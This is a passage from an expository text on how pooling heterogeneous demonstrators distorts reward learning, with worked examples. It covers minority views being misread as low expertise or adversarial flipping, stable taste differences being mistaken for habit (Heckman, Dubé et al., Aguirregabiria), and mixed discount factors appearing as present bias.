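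### Seven against three

Suppose ten demonstrators each choose 100 times between two options, only one of which has a certain feature. Seven give the feature a weight of +1 and three give it −1, and all have β = 1. The seven pick the option with the feature 73% of the time and the three pick it 27% of the time, so it is picked 59% of the time overall. A plain pooled fit therefore gives the feature a weight of log(0.592/0.408) = +0.37, which is attenuated like the weights in the canteen example.

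The model can instead give each demonstrator their own non-negative β_i, leaving out the biases for now. If θ is positive, this model can't predict that anyone avoids the feature. The closest it can get to the three demonstrators' 27% is 50%, at β_i = 0.

At the pooled weight, the model predicts 59% for everyone. The seven exceed this by 14 percentage points, so the gradient raises their β_i, and the three fall short by 32 points, so it lowers theirs. As the three count for less, the shared weight θ increases. Their β_i falls to zero, because even there the model predicts 50%, well above their 27%. Their choices then no longer affect θ, which settles at +1.

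The table compares the possible fits, scaled so that the largest reliability is 1. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

| Model | Shared weight | β of the seven | β of the three | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, one β | +0.37 | 1 | 1 | −676 |
| One reward, personal β ≥ 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | −615 |
| One reward, β of either sign | +1 | 1 | −1 | −582 |
| The same, reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | −582 |
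| Two rewards | +1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | −582 |

Giving each demonstrator a personal reliability improves the log-likelihood by about 61 units for nine extra parameters, so any standard test would favour this model over plain pooling. An analyst relying on that fit would wrongly conclude that three of the ten demonstrators choose at random, because the model cannot represent a consistent dislike. Random choosers would pick the feature half the time, but the raw choices show that these three pick it less often.

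The new estimate of +1 is also further from the group's average weight of +0.4 than the pooled estimate of +0.37 is. If the feature costs 0.5 on the same scale, it is not worth providing for the average demonstrator. The pooled weight correctly implies this, whereas the new weight implies that the feature is worth providing.

Sometimes the best fit treats the larger group as random instead. If the three had a weight of −2, they would choose so consistently that treating them as random would lower the likelihood more than treating the seven as random. The best fit would then have a negative shared weight and set the reliability of all seven to zero. An optimiser that started from the pooled weight, here +0.19, would still end at the majority's reward, because that is a local optimum.

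Fitting a single β_i per person can also discard evidence about preferences that everyone shares. Suppose half the choices concern a second feature, which all ten demonstrators value at +1. The best β_i for the three is still zero, because they agree with the shared reward on half the questions and oppose it just as strongly on the other half. The fit therefore loses their evidence about the second feature. A model in which expertise varies by state, as Beliaev and colleagues allow, would keep that evidence but still discard the three's choices wherever they disagree with the shared reward.

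Restoring the biases keeps the information about what each person wants but labels their differences as bias. With β = 1 for everyone and a squared penalty, the shared weight is the average, +0.4, and each of the three has a bias of −1.4. With an absolute-value penalty, the shared weight would be the median, +1, and each of the three would have a bias of −2, while the other seven would have none. Reading θ + ε_i as what person i wants would recover all ten preferences, but Beliaev and Pedarsani interpret ε_i as error and derive the final policy from the shared reward alone.

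### Flipping the dissenters' answers

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let reliabilities be negative. Their experts compare pairs of trajectories, and expert k prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−α_k (R_i − R_j))),

where R is the shared reward and α_k is the expert's *trust*. A positive α_k means that the answers count as given, zero means that they are ignored, and a negative value means that they count in reverse. In the example, the three get a trust of −1, and each of their choices against the feature becomes evidence for it. The fit is now perfect, but it gives the three the opposite of what they want.

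Reversing the signs of R and of every α_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can determine whether three people or seven are adversaries. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start training with a reward of zero and equal trust in every expert, so that all experts have equal influence on the first step and the larger group determines its direction.

In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, the method always recovered the true reward. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it never did. Across simulations of all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and adversarial experts, it recovered the true reward about 99% of the time on average when reliable experts outnumbered adversaries.

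One of those 66 mixtures has seven reliable experts and three adversaries. A simulated adversary has α = −1, so it gives exactly the same answers as a sincere person whose reward is −R. The experiment therefore includes people who want the opposite, but it counts reversing their answers as a success.

Most real dissenters oppose the majority on only some questions. In the two-feature example, the best trust value for the three is zero even when negative values are allowed, so they look careless rather than hostile. Hosseini and colleagues similarly found that the method assigned a trust near zero or slightly positive to an adversary that reversed its answers only part of the time.

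### How the tests define a good demonstrator

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, explicitly assume one true reward and measure every source against a single ideal judge. In their autonomous driving example, users and safety engineers weigh comfort and safety differently, and they count such differences as imperfection. They contrast this with research that treats differing preferences as several valid objectives.

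Shi and colleagues' guarantee concerns *regret*, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes. With M sources, regret grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, where ω is an upper limit on the difference between any source's choice probabilities and the ideal judge's, summed over all episodes. The guarantee is useful when errors are occasional or fade over time. But if the ideal judge has a weight of +1 in the example, a person with −1 differs from it by 0.462 in every comparison, which adds up to 462 over 1,000 episodes. One lasting dissenter is enough to make the guarantee nearly useless, and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their paper is theoretical and includes no test on human judges.

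The allowances that Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator require the same decision in advance. In the one-feature example, suppose the option with the feature is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The seven then fall 0.27 short of the best return, and the three fall 0.73 short. If the other option is worth 1 instead, the shortfalls swap. Allowing the seven 0.3 and the three 0.8 therefore rules out the minority's reward, and reversing the allowances rules out the majority's.

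Kim and colleagues' tests could not reveal this problem, because the simulated demonstrators had the same goal and differed only in what they knew. In one test, they crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew about a single portal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the shortfall for a maximum-entropy fit fell from 0.564 to 0.550. In the other test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools.

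Much of the evidence for expertise estimation also comes from tests in which demonstrators did not form groups with different preferences. In the simplest tests by Beliaev and colleagues, ten demonstrators shared one trained policy and replaced some of its actions with random ones. Beliaev and Pedarsani added biases in a grid world, but drew them from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the five demonstrators varied around one true reward. Their method improved on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3% on average over 121 combinations of bias and noise.

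*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on labels from 227 real annotators who often disagreed. The method estimates the probability that each annotator's label is correct and, when a label looks wrong, trains a language model towards the opposite answer. The share of comparisons that the resulting model won rose from 39.3% to 44.4% for one base model and from 26.4% to 28.8% for another. However, another language model judged those comparisons, so the gain does not show whether the annotators whose labels the method gave less weight were careless or wanted different answers.

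### When disagreement really is lack of skill

Defenders of these methods can reply that many tasks have an outcome anyone can check. A square nut is either on its rod or not, and nearly all chess players are trying to win. On such tasks, people often differ in skill, and estimating those differences helps.

| Test | Source of the differences | Pooled | With expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles (reward) | One competent demonstrator in ten | 0.18 | 0.91 |
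| Robot arm placing a nut (success rate) | Six human operators | 61.6% | 66.4% |
| Lunar Lander (relative to best demonstrator) | Simulated noise and bias | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Q*bert (game score) | A trained agent and human players | 8,182 | 9,336 |

The first two rows are from Beliaev and colleagues, who compared their method with behaviour cloning. The last two are from Beliaev and Pedarsani, who compared theirs with a pooled method called inverse soft-Q learning. The robot result is the most relevant because it used human operators who really differed in skill. It is an average over seven combinations of operators. Both methods reached 78.0% with data from all six operators, so the advantage came from the smaller datasets. In Q*bert, the human recordings also differed in colour and frame rate, so part of the gain may come from handling those differences.

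Chess ratings provide an independent check on the expertise estimates. Beliaev and colleagues took king-and-pawn endgames from about 10 million online games and divided the players into five groups by rating. Without using the ratings or the rules of the game, the method estimated expertise levels that rose in the same order as the ratings, though only from 0.921 to 0.933.

### Telling the two apart

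Checking whether people agree with others cannot separate dissent from incompetence, but checking whether they agree with themselves helps. In the one-feature example, each of the ten demonstrators would give the same answer to a repeated question 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random chooser. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators by how well their answers hold up over time and under changes of wording and order. Consistent dissenters would keep their weight under this score, but so would people who are consistently mistaken, like the demonstrators who always walk past a portal they have never heard of.

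Further questions can rule out some kinds of mistake. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks a demonstrator to pay attention to a neglected feature. When inferring the reward, the robot treats the new demonstrations as highly reliable about that feature and much less reliable about the others. This can show whether someone overlooked the feature or gave it little weight. The method still assumes one underlying reward, but it would also help with dissenters. If the three keep avoiding the feature after someone has pointed it out and explained what it does, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

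Group membership is another source of evidence. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group of annotators, along with each annotator's competence. It was tested on 150 simulated annotators, split 80% to 20% between two groups, who sometimes truly disagreed and sometimes answered at random. Its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct answer for everyone. On real politeness ratings, the method predicted each group's answers better, but on offensiveness ratings it made no significant difference. The method assumes that members of a group agree, so a dissenter within a group still looks incompetent.

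Recovering a small group's opinions also takes a lot of data. With five labels per item, Ivey and colleagues recovered the opinions of a group making up 30% of annotators with 92% accuracy, but they would have needed more than 15 labels per item for a group of 10%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three annotators each, and concludes that a two-to-one split could arise because one annotator has a different threshold or misread the post. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) attributes its lowest reliability scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few examples.

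Expertise estimates are even less reliable on two-option questions. Someone who picks one option 73% of the time could be perfectly following a policy that picks it 73% of the time, or could have expertise 0.46 and be imitating a policy that always picks it. *REALM* (2026), which learns one expertise number per annotator, reports an estimate of 0.28 on a two-option task for an annotator whose true value was 0.9. On tasks with more options, its estimates for annotators with that true value were between 0.81 and 0.99.

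## Stable differences between people read as habit

People who have done something before are more likely to do it again. For example, a driver who took the tunnel yesterday is more likely than others to take it today. Economists call this *state dependence* if making the choice changes a person's later preferences or options. But the same pattern appears when people differ and their choices don't change them, because a driver who took the tunnel yesterday probably likes the tunnel. The state dependence is then called *spurious*. A pooled fit ignores who made each choice, so if its reward can depend on past choices, it attributes lasting differences between people to habit.

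Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses urns of red and black balls to distinguish stable differences between people from habit. Each person draws one ball a year from their own urn and works that year if the ball is red.

- If all urns have the same mixture and everyone puts the ball back, past draws predict nothing.
- If the urns have different mixtures, someone who has drawn red before probably has many red balls and will probably draw red again. No draw changes any urn, so there is no state dependence.
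- If all urns start alike but every red draw adds more red balls, each draw changes the person's later chances. This is true state dependence.
- If all urns start alike and someone swaps a few balls at random after each draw, whatever its colour, recent draws help predict the next one but older draws matter less and less. This corresponds to tastes that drift for reasons unrelated to past choices.

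Whether a pattern comes from habit or from stable differences between people matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour. In Heckman's example, some economists argued that keeping people in work during a slump lowers unemployment for years, because people out of work miss the experience that makes them employable. Others assumed that people merely differ in how prone they are to unemployment, in which case the benefit ends with the policy.

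### A habit that nobody has

Suppose people choose between A and B once a day. Half of them, the A-lovers, choose A 90% of the time, and the other half, the B-lovers, choose it 10% of the time. Each choice is independent of the person's earlier ones, so nobody has a habit. Yet people who chose A yesterday choose it again today 82% of the time, as in the example of the ring-road and town drivers, who had these same probabilities when they left home.

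If the analyst leaves past choices out of the reward, the pooled fit describes people who are indifferent between A and B. If the analyst adds a reward for repeating the last choice, that reward must make the softmax rule repeat 82% of choices, so it equals log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The estimate is the same if the model assumes people plan ahead, because the options are symmetric and having just chosen A has the same future value as having just chosen B.

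The table compares this habit model with the real population.

| Latest choices, oldest first | Real chance that A comes next | Habit model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 82% |
| A, A | 89% | 82% |
| B, A | 50% | 82% |
| A, A, A | 90% | 82% |

In the real population, the chance that a person chooses A next depends on how often they have chosen A, not on the order. After one A and one B, the person is equally likely to belong to either group, so the chance is 50%. After two A's, it is 89%. A model that uses only the last choice can't produce both numbers, because it treats B then A the same as two A's. An analyst who notices the misfit might add a reward for matching the choice before last. The two rewards then come out at 1.05 each, and the imaginary person described by the model seems to have a longer memory.

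The habit model predicts badly when something forces people to change their choice. Suppose B closes for a day, so everybody takes A. The habit model predicts that 82% will choose A the next day and 70% the day after, but the actual share is 50% on both days.

### Selection among survivors

Past choices can also enter a model through the state. In Rust's model, for example, a bus engine reaches high mileage only if nobody replaced it earlier.

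Suppose half the owners of some new machines replace them with probability 5% each period, whatever the machine's age, and the other half do so with probability 30%. At first the pooled replacement rate is 17.5%. After five periods, 77% of the first group's original machines are still running, but only 17% of the second group's. Most of the remaining machines belong to the first group, so the pooled rate has fallen to 9.5%.

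A model with a single owner can fit the falling replacement rate only if older machines are more attractive to keep. If that owner ignores the future, the log-odds of replacement equal the running cost minus a constant. The log-odds fall by 0.71 over the five periods, so the running cost seems to fall by 0.71 too, although age has no effect on either group.

Real running costs usually rise with age, but selection can hide this. Suppose the log-odds of replacement now rise by 0.2 each period for both groups, starting from the same probabilities of 5% and 30%.

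| Age in periods | Slow replacers | Fast replacers | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 34.4% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 39.0% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 53.8% | 16.9% |

As a machine ages, each owner becomes much more likely to replace it, but the replacement rate pooled across owners barely changes. An analyst who models the pooled data as coming from one owner would conclude that age adds almost nothing to the cost of keeping a machine. In a Rust-type model, unrecorded differences between engines or managers lower the estimated cost of mileage in the same way.

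Selection also affects choices that people face only after an earlier choice. In the example of ring-road and town drivers, the pooled policy sends 74% of drivers at the junction through the tunnel, because most of them are ring-road drivers. If the town closes its own road, everyone must pass the junction. Half the drivers there are then town drivers and the tunnel's share is 50%, but the pooled reward still predicts 74%.

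### Women who always work or never do

Heckman measured how large the error is in the employment of married American women, using yearly records for 198 women aged 45 to 59 and 332 aged 30 to 44. In the first three years, about 80% of the older women worked either every year or not at all. In the model, a woman works when the value of working, including a random term, exceeds the value of not working. Each recent year of work adds a fixed amount to the value of working.

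When Heckman assumed that women with the same recorded traits differ only by chance from year to year, he estimated the effect of a recent year of work at 1.46 for the older women and 1.14 for the younger ones. When he allowed for lasting differences between women, the estimate for the older women fell to 0.14 in the most general version of the model and 0.27 in the version he preferred. The estimate for the younger women fell to 0.12, which was not distinguishable from zero. Ignoring lasting differences therefore overstated the effect by a factor of five to ten. Recent work probably still has a modest effect for the older women, although in one of Heckman's two tests it was just short of significance.

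Heckman then used the models to predict the older women's employment in the next three years. Of the 198 women, 76 worked in all three. The model with habit but no lasting differences predicted 2, and a model with neither predicted 37. Employment in the previous year was therefore a poor stand-in for a woman's lasting characteristics, and including it made the forecasts worse.

An inflated habit weight also distorts the other weights. Children reduce the chance that a woman works, so mothers of several children tend to have worked less in the past. A habit weight that is too large therefore absorbs part of the effect of children, and the fit understates that effect. The model without lasting differences between women also greatly overstated how strongly women's employment responds to national unemployment.

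Differences between people can fade over time. The unrecorded differences between the women faded slowly, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. A model with permanent differences and no effect of recent work fitted worse. Analysts who allow for differences between people but assume the wrong pattern over time can still misjudge the effect of habit.

### Margarine and orange juice

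Shoppers' purchase records allow stronger tests, because prices keep changing. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied 429 American households that bought tubs of margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice between 1993 and 1995. In their model, a household's reward for buying a brand depends on its taste for the brand, the price, and a bonus if it bought that brand last time. They call this bonus *inertia*.

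Many earlier studies assumed that households' tastes follow a normal distribution. Dubé and colleagues point out that this assumption can produce a false finding of inertia. If some households love a brand and others dislike it, a single bell curve puts too many households in the middle, and their consistent buying or avoidance of the brand is then mistaken for inertia. Dubé and colleagues therefore modeled tastes as a mixture of five normal distributions, which can have several peaks. The estimated tastes for one margarine brand, Shedd's, had two peaks.

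The table shows how well each version fits, measured by log marginal likelihood, which penalises unnecessary flexibility. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Margarine | Orange juice |
|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, no inertia | −10,755 | −7,612 |
| Same tastes, with inertia | −8,175 | −6,297 |
| Differing tastes, no inertia | −5,575 | −4,528 |
| Differing tastes, with inertia | −5,551 | −4,434 |
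| Differing tastes, with inertia, shuffled purchases | −5,581 | −4,503 |

If all households have the same tastes, adding inertia improves the fit by 2,580 units for margarine and 1,315 for orange juice. Once tastes can differ, it adds only 24 and 94. Most of what looked like inertia in the pooled model was therefore a difference between households. (For the margarine model with differing tastes and inertia, Dubé and colleagues print both −5,501 and −5,551. The second figure fits their other comparisons, and with the first the gain would be 74.)

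For the last row, Dubé and colleagues shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips and refitted the model. If the inertia bonus only makes up for poorly modelled tastes, the order should not matter. In the A-and-B example, shuffling each person's choices leaves the repeat rate at 82% and the estimated reward at 1.52. In the real data, the advantage of the inertia model disappeared for margarine and shrank from 94 to 25 units for orange juice. The order of purchases therefore matters, as it would if inertia were real. The remaining 25 units for orange juice suggest that even five normal distributions may not capture all the differences in taste, although some of the gap could be error in computing the fit. In short records, a real habit can also partly survive shuffling, because it leads identical people to different favourites.

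Shuffling does not rule out tastes that drift over time, since drift also makes neighbouring purchases alike. Price discounts help separate drift from inertia because they give people a reason to switch that has little to do with their tastes. Nearly 60% of the orange juice that households bought outside their favourite product was on offer at the time. If inertia is real, some people who switch for a discount should stay with the new brand when the price goes back up, and drifting tastes alone would not cause this. Dubé and colleagues found that inertia was about as strong after a discounted purchase of orange juice as after any other purchase, and only slightly weaker for margarine.

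A related test replaced inertia in the model with the prices from the household's last purchase. Old prices should affect today's choice only if they affected an earlier choice that still matters. Adding them improved the fit by 58 units for margarine and 139 for orange juice. This is good evidence of inertia but not conclusive, because shoppers may also use old prices to guess future ones.

For the median household, the remaining inertia is worth 44 cents on margarine (28% of the average price) and 56 cents on orange juice (21%), which is enough to matter to a shop. It might reflect the effort of looking for another brand, but displays that drew attention to other brands of orange juice did not weaken it.

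### What happened before the record began

An analyst who allows for different tastes can still mistake them for habit by mishandling the start of the record. A household's first recorded purchase depends on the brand it bought before, which the record usually leaves out. Economists call this the *initial conditions problem*.

*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) compares two common shortcuts for setting a household's initial brand loyalty. In the first, the analyst assumes the household had none when the record began. Any inertia behind the first purchase then counts as taste, so the estimate of inertia is too low. In the second, the analyst infers loyalty from the first purchase and treats the choice of that brand as random. But households tend to start with a brand they like, so if a household buys the same brand throughout,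 the fit attributes too much of the repetition to inertia and the estimate is too high.

The correction assumes that purchases had settled into a stable long-run pattern before the record started. For any set of tastes, the model gives the long-run probability that a household is loyal to each brand, and the method draws each household's starting brand from those probabilities while it estimates the tastes. The table gives the average inertia under each approach. The true value in the simulations is 1.

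| Data | No loyalty at the start | First brand treated as chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, at least 5 purchases each | 0.71 | 3.58 | 1.01 |
| Simulated, at least 100 purchases each | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Margarine, 1993–1995 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| Margarine, 2006–2011 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |

With an inertia of 1.14, a household's odds of buying a brand are about 3 times as high if it bought that brand last time. The two shortcuts would give factors of about 2 and 22. The starting point matters unless the records are very long, because many households rarely switch brands. In one simulation with 30 shopping trips per household, 45% of households never left their starting brand.

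The correction uses the same 1993–1995 margarine data as the earlier study by Dubé and two colleagues, who wrote the correction with a fourth researcher. They conclude that the earlier study understated inertia. The correction therefore strengthens the case for a real effect, and it shows that errors at the start of a record can make the estimate too high or too low.

When Simonov and colleagues simulated households with different tastes and no inertia, both shortcuts gave inertia estimates close to zero. The two shortcuts err in opposite directions, so analysts can use them to quickly check the likely range of inertia. This check works only if inertia is positive or zero, so it fails for people who prefer to alternate.

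### Comparing histories that differ only in order

Some estimators remove tastes from the calculation. The four-day histories B, B, A, A and B, A, B, A both start with B, end with A, and contain A twice. Someone without a habit who chooses A with probability p produces each of them with probability p²(1 − p)², so the two are equally common in any mixture of such people. In the example with the A-lovers and B-lovers, each history makes up 0.81% of records. The habit model with a reward of 1.52 predicts 6.1% for the first and 0.3% for the second.

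If people do have a habit, the history with fewer switches is more common, and the log of the ratio of the two histories' frequencies is twice the reward for repeating a choice. The comparison recovers this reward without assuming anything about how tastes vary between people. It also avoids the starting-point problem because both histories begin with the same choice.

The first choice, the last choice and the number of A's together form a *sufficient statistic* for the person's taste, so the rest of the history adds no information about it. A *fixed-effects* estimator compares only histories with the same sufficient statistic. Gary Chamberlain had shown by 1985 that this works for people who ignore the future. With a *finite-mixture* estimator, the analyst instead assumes a small number of types and estimates their sizes and rewards together.

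Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compared the approaches on simulated records of 1,000 people who each made four choices. The habit weight is how much choosing an option last time adds to its value now. In the simulations below, people's tastes varied widely and continuously.

| True habit weight | One type | Two types | Fixed effects |
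|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.25 | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| −1.0 | 1.72 | −0.36 | −1.01 |

In the second row, people prefer not to repeat their choices, but the pooled fit estimates that they prefer to repeat them. A model with two types gets the sign of this preference right but not its size, because two types are too few to capture tastes that vary continuously. When the simulated population consisted of two types, the two-type model was accurate and more precise than fixed effects.

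Fixed effects make estimates less precise because people who never change their choice contribute nothing to them. They also leave the distribution of tastes unknown, but Aguirregabiria and Carro prove that four recorded choices per person are still enough to calculate how much habit changes behaviour on average.

Aguirregabiria and Carro applied this to 9,562 ketchup purchases by 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Shoppers were 12 to 22 percentage points more likely to buy a brand if they had bought it last time than its market share alone would suggest. State dependence accounted for at most 2.5 of those points for any brand, and differences in taste explained the rest. They contrast this result with earlier studies of similar data, such as Michael Keane's from 1997, that assumed a particular form for the distribution of tastes. Their model leaves out prices and sets the habit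 weight of Heinz, which has two-thirds of the market, to zero, so its estimate for Heinz is hard to interpret.

The small share for ketchup can be consistent with the sizeable inertia for margarine, because habit changes a choice mainly when the person is close to indifferent. An inertia of 1.14 raises a 50% chance of buying a brand to 76%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. In a market where most households have firm favourites, even strong inertia may add little to the average repeat rate.

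### Machines, planning and Harold Zurcher's buses

Comparing histories becomes harder when people plan ahead, because a person's taste then affects the long-run value of each option as well as its immediate reward. In *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2019) work out when tastes still cancel out of the comparison.

If only the most recent choice matters, the future value of choosing A today depends on today's choice and the person's taste, but not on yesterday's choice. That value therefore becomes part of a constant for that person, and comparing B, B, A, A with B, A, B, A works as before.

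The age of a machine is harder to handle. Suppose an owner ignores the future. In one history, the owner keeps a new machine for two periods, replaces it, and keeps the next for four. In another, the owner keeps the first machine for three periods, replaces it, and keeps the next for three. Both histories contain six periods of keeping and one replacement. If the log-odds of replacement rise by 0.2 with each period of a machine's age, the second history is exp(0.2) = 1.22 times as common as the first for every owner. The same ratio therefore holds in the mixed population, even though the pooled replacement rate hardly changes with age.

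An owner who plans ahead also considers the later consequences of keeping the machine, which depend on both its age and the owner's type. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that this method then gives no information about the cost of ageing unless that cost stops rising at some age. Even if it does, the method recovers only the last increase before the cost levels off.

A test of the method used 1,000 simulated machines whose replacement costs varied around 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The true cost of each period of age was 1, up to the third period. The table gives the average estimate of that cost when the record covers different periods.

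| Estimator | Periods 1–7 | Periods 1–14 | Periods 8–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Two types | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Fixed effects | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The pooled fit underestimates the cost by about 40% or more, and more data do not reduce this error. Selection causes only part of it. The extra variation between machines also shrinks every weight, as in the canteen example. The two-type model does well on the short record, which begins when all the machines are new. It does worse on the record that begins in period 8 because it does not account for how the machines reached their ages by then.

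Aguirregabiria and colleagues could not show that the buses in Rust's real data differ. They replaced mileage with age, which is almost as informative, and fitted a two-type model from thousands of starting points, but it always collapsed to a single type. The fixed-effects method could use only the 59 buses whose engines Zurcher had replaced at least once. It estimated the last yearly increase in running cost at 1.70, with a standard error of 1.02, while the pooled fit gave between 0.35 and 0.45. The difference was not statistically significant.

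The size of that difference is a poor guide to how much the buses differ, because the fixed-effects estimate assumes that costs level off after three years, while the pooled model fits best when they level off after five or six. Under the same three-year assumption, the pooled model gives 2.0 to 2.1, close to the fixed-effects figure. Rust's comparison of newer and older buses found moderate evidence that their costs differ, but the sample is too small to show how much this matters.

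### Rewards that look back

In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward can depend on past actions if the state records them. For example, a self-driving car's reward may penalize lane changes, which requires the state to include the current lane. The likelihood is then the same as in a dynamic discrete choice model, so stable differences between demonstrators can be mistaken for habit in the same way.

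Suppose half the demonstrators choose the left lane in 90% of their decisions and the other half choose the right lane in 90%, independently each time. Fitting one reward function to all of them gives the same numbers as in the earlier example, with no preference for either lane and a reward of 1.52 for staying in the current lane, although no driver has such a reward. If roadworks force a car out of its lane, a planner with this reward will usually keep it in the new one, whereas nine out of ten demonstrators forced out of their favourite lane would go back at the next decision.

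A reward that depends on many past actions predicts undisturbed behaviour better, because a long history shows which group a driver belongs to. After ten choices of the left lane, both the model and the real drivers choose it again about 90% of the time. But if roadworks forced all ten choices, the history gives no information about the driver's taste, and the model still predicts 90% when the real share is 50%. A close fit to recorded trips therefore gives little protection against this error.

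To separate habit from taste, the analyst needs linked choices from each demonstrator, as with any mixed population, but here the choices must also be consecutive. Adding the previous action to each state in an unlinked log is not enough, because comparing B, B, A, A with B, A, B, A requires four choices in a row from the same person. Events that force people to switch are even more useful. A temporary closure affects drivers in much the same way as a discount affects shoppers. If drivers had to use the tunnel while the bridge was closed, and afterward use it more often than they did before the closure at the same toll, the experience has probably changed their preferences.

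## Mixed populations read as one biased person

The pooled fit in the previous section described a driver with a habit that nobody had. Pooling can similarly produce several traits that economists and psychologists treat as departures from rational choice.

### Impatience that fades with distance

Suppose half of a population values a reward a year away at 0.9 of its value today, and the other half at 0.5. Each person applies their own factor again for every further year, so nobody's plans change just because time passes. The table shows what a euro at each delay is worth today.

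| Delay | Patient half | Impatient half | Average | Factor for the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 years | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 10 years | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The average falls steeply at first and then more slowly, because the impatient half soon gives distant rewards almost no weight, so what remains comes mostly from the patient half. In one person, economists call this pattern *present bias*, and it leads people to change their minds as rewards get closer. An agent with the average weights would take €100 now over €135 in a year, since 135 × 0.70 is 94.5. If both payments are a year further off, the same agent prefers to wait for the €135 (71.6 against 70). In the actual population, the patient people wait and the impatient ones take the €100 in both cases.

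A mixed population can reproduce the standard models of present bias exactly. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t), the formula for *hyperbolic discounting*. In another common model, the weight drops sharply once after today and then shrinks by a constant factor. A population in which 30% care only about today and 70% have a yearly discount factor of 0.9 reproduces this model, with a factor of 0.63 for the first year and 0.9 for every later one.

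People differ enough in patience for this to matter. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reviews a survey of about 7,000 students in 53 countries. The median country's discount rate was 100% a year, a discount factor of 0.5, while Australia's was 14%, a factor of 0.88. In another survey, of 80,000 people in 76 countries, 86.5% of the variation in patience was within countries, so analysing each country separately would not remove the problem.

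Whether pooled data show the bias depends on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median. Jackson and Yariv argue that treating a mixed population as homogeneous amounts to estimating the sum of its members' utilities. This holds when the analyst takes the mean of the present values people state. The median does not show the bias, because the person with the median discount factor has the median present value at every delay, so the median falls at a constant rate.

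Choices can also differ from utilities, because they depend on how decisively people choose. If people follow the softmax rule and a €10 difference in present value shifts the log-odds by 1, 47% of the population waits for the €135 when the alternative is €100 now, and 52% waits when both payments are a year later. A single agent with a constant discount factor can't cross 50% this way, because the extra year multiplies both values by the same number. But if people choose ten times as decisively, 50% wait in both cases and the reversal disappears.

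### Why a group cannot discount like one person

Jackson and Yariv also prove that the problem goes beyond averaging. They consider a group that shares one stream of consumption, such as a household budget, and a *collective utility function* that ranks possible streams on the group's behalf. They impose two main conditions:

- *Unanimity*, a weak form of Pareto efficiency, requires that if every member prefers one stream to another, the collective function does too.
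- *Time consistency*, as they define it, requires that the ranking of two streams stays the same when both move one period later, and that it ignores periods in which the streams are equal.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans had earlier proved that a continuous, time-consistent function must be a discounted sum with one constant factor. Jackson and Yariv proved that if all members have different discount factors, a smooth collective function can be time-consistent and respect unanimous preferences only by copying one member's preferences. Any rule that gives weight to more than one member therefore violates at least one of these conditions.

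An example based on theirs shows why. One member cares only about the first period (a discount factor of 0), the other weighs all periods equally (a factor of 1), and the collective function uses the average, 0.5. Compare the streams 10, 10, 10 and 11, 4, 16. The impatient member prefers the second stream, 11 to 10, and so does the patient one, 31 to 30. But the collective function prefers the first, 17.5 to 17. Impatient members will give up consumption in the middle for a little more at the start, and patient members will give it up for more at the end. Whenever the collective factor lies between the members' factors and matches none of them, there is a pair of streams for which every member prefers one and the collective function prefers the other.

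The argument requires at least three periods and members with different discount factors. If members share a discount factor but enjoy consumption differently, averaging their utilities respects unanimity and keeps discounting constant. If a group drops constant discounting but still adds up discounted utilities across periods, it must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities to respect unanimity. When members all enjoy consumption in the same way, that sum is present-biased unless it matches a single member's utility.

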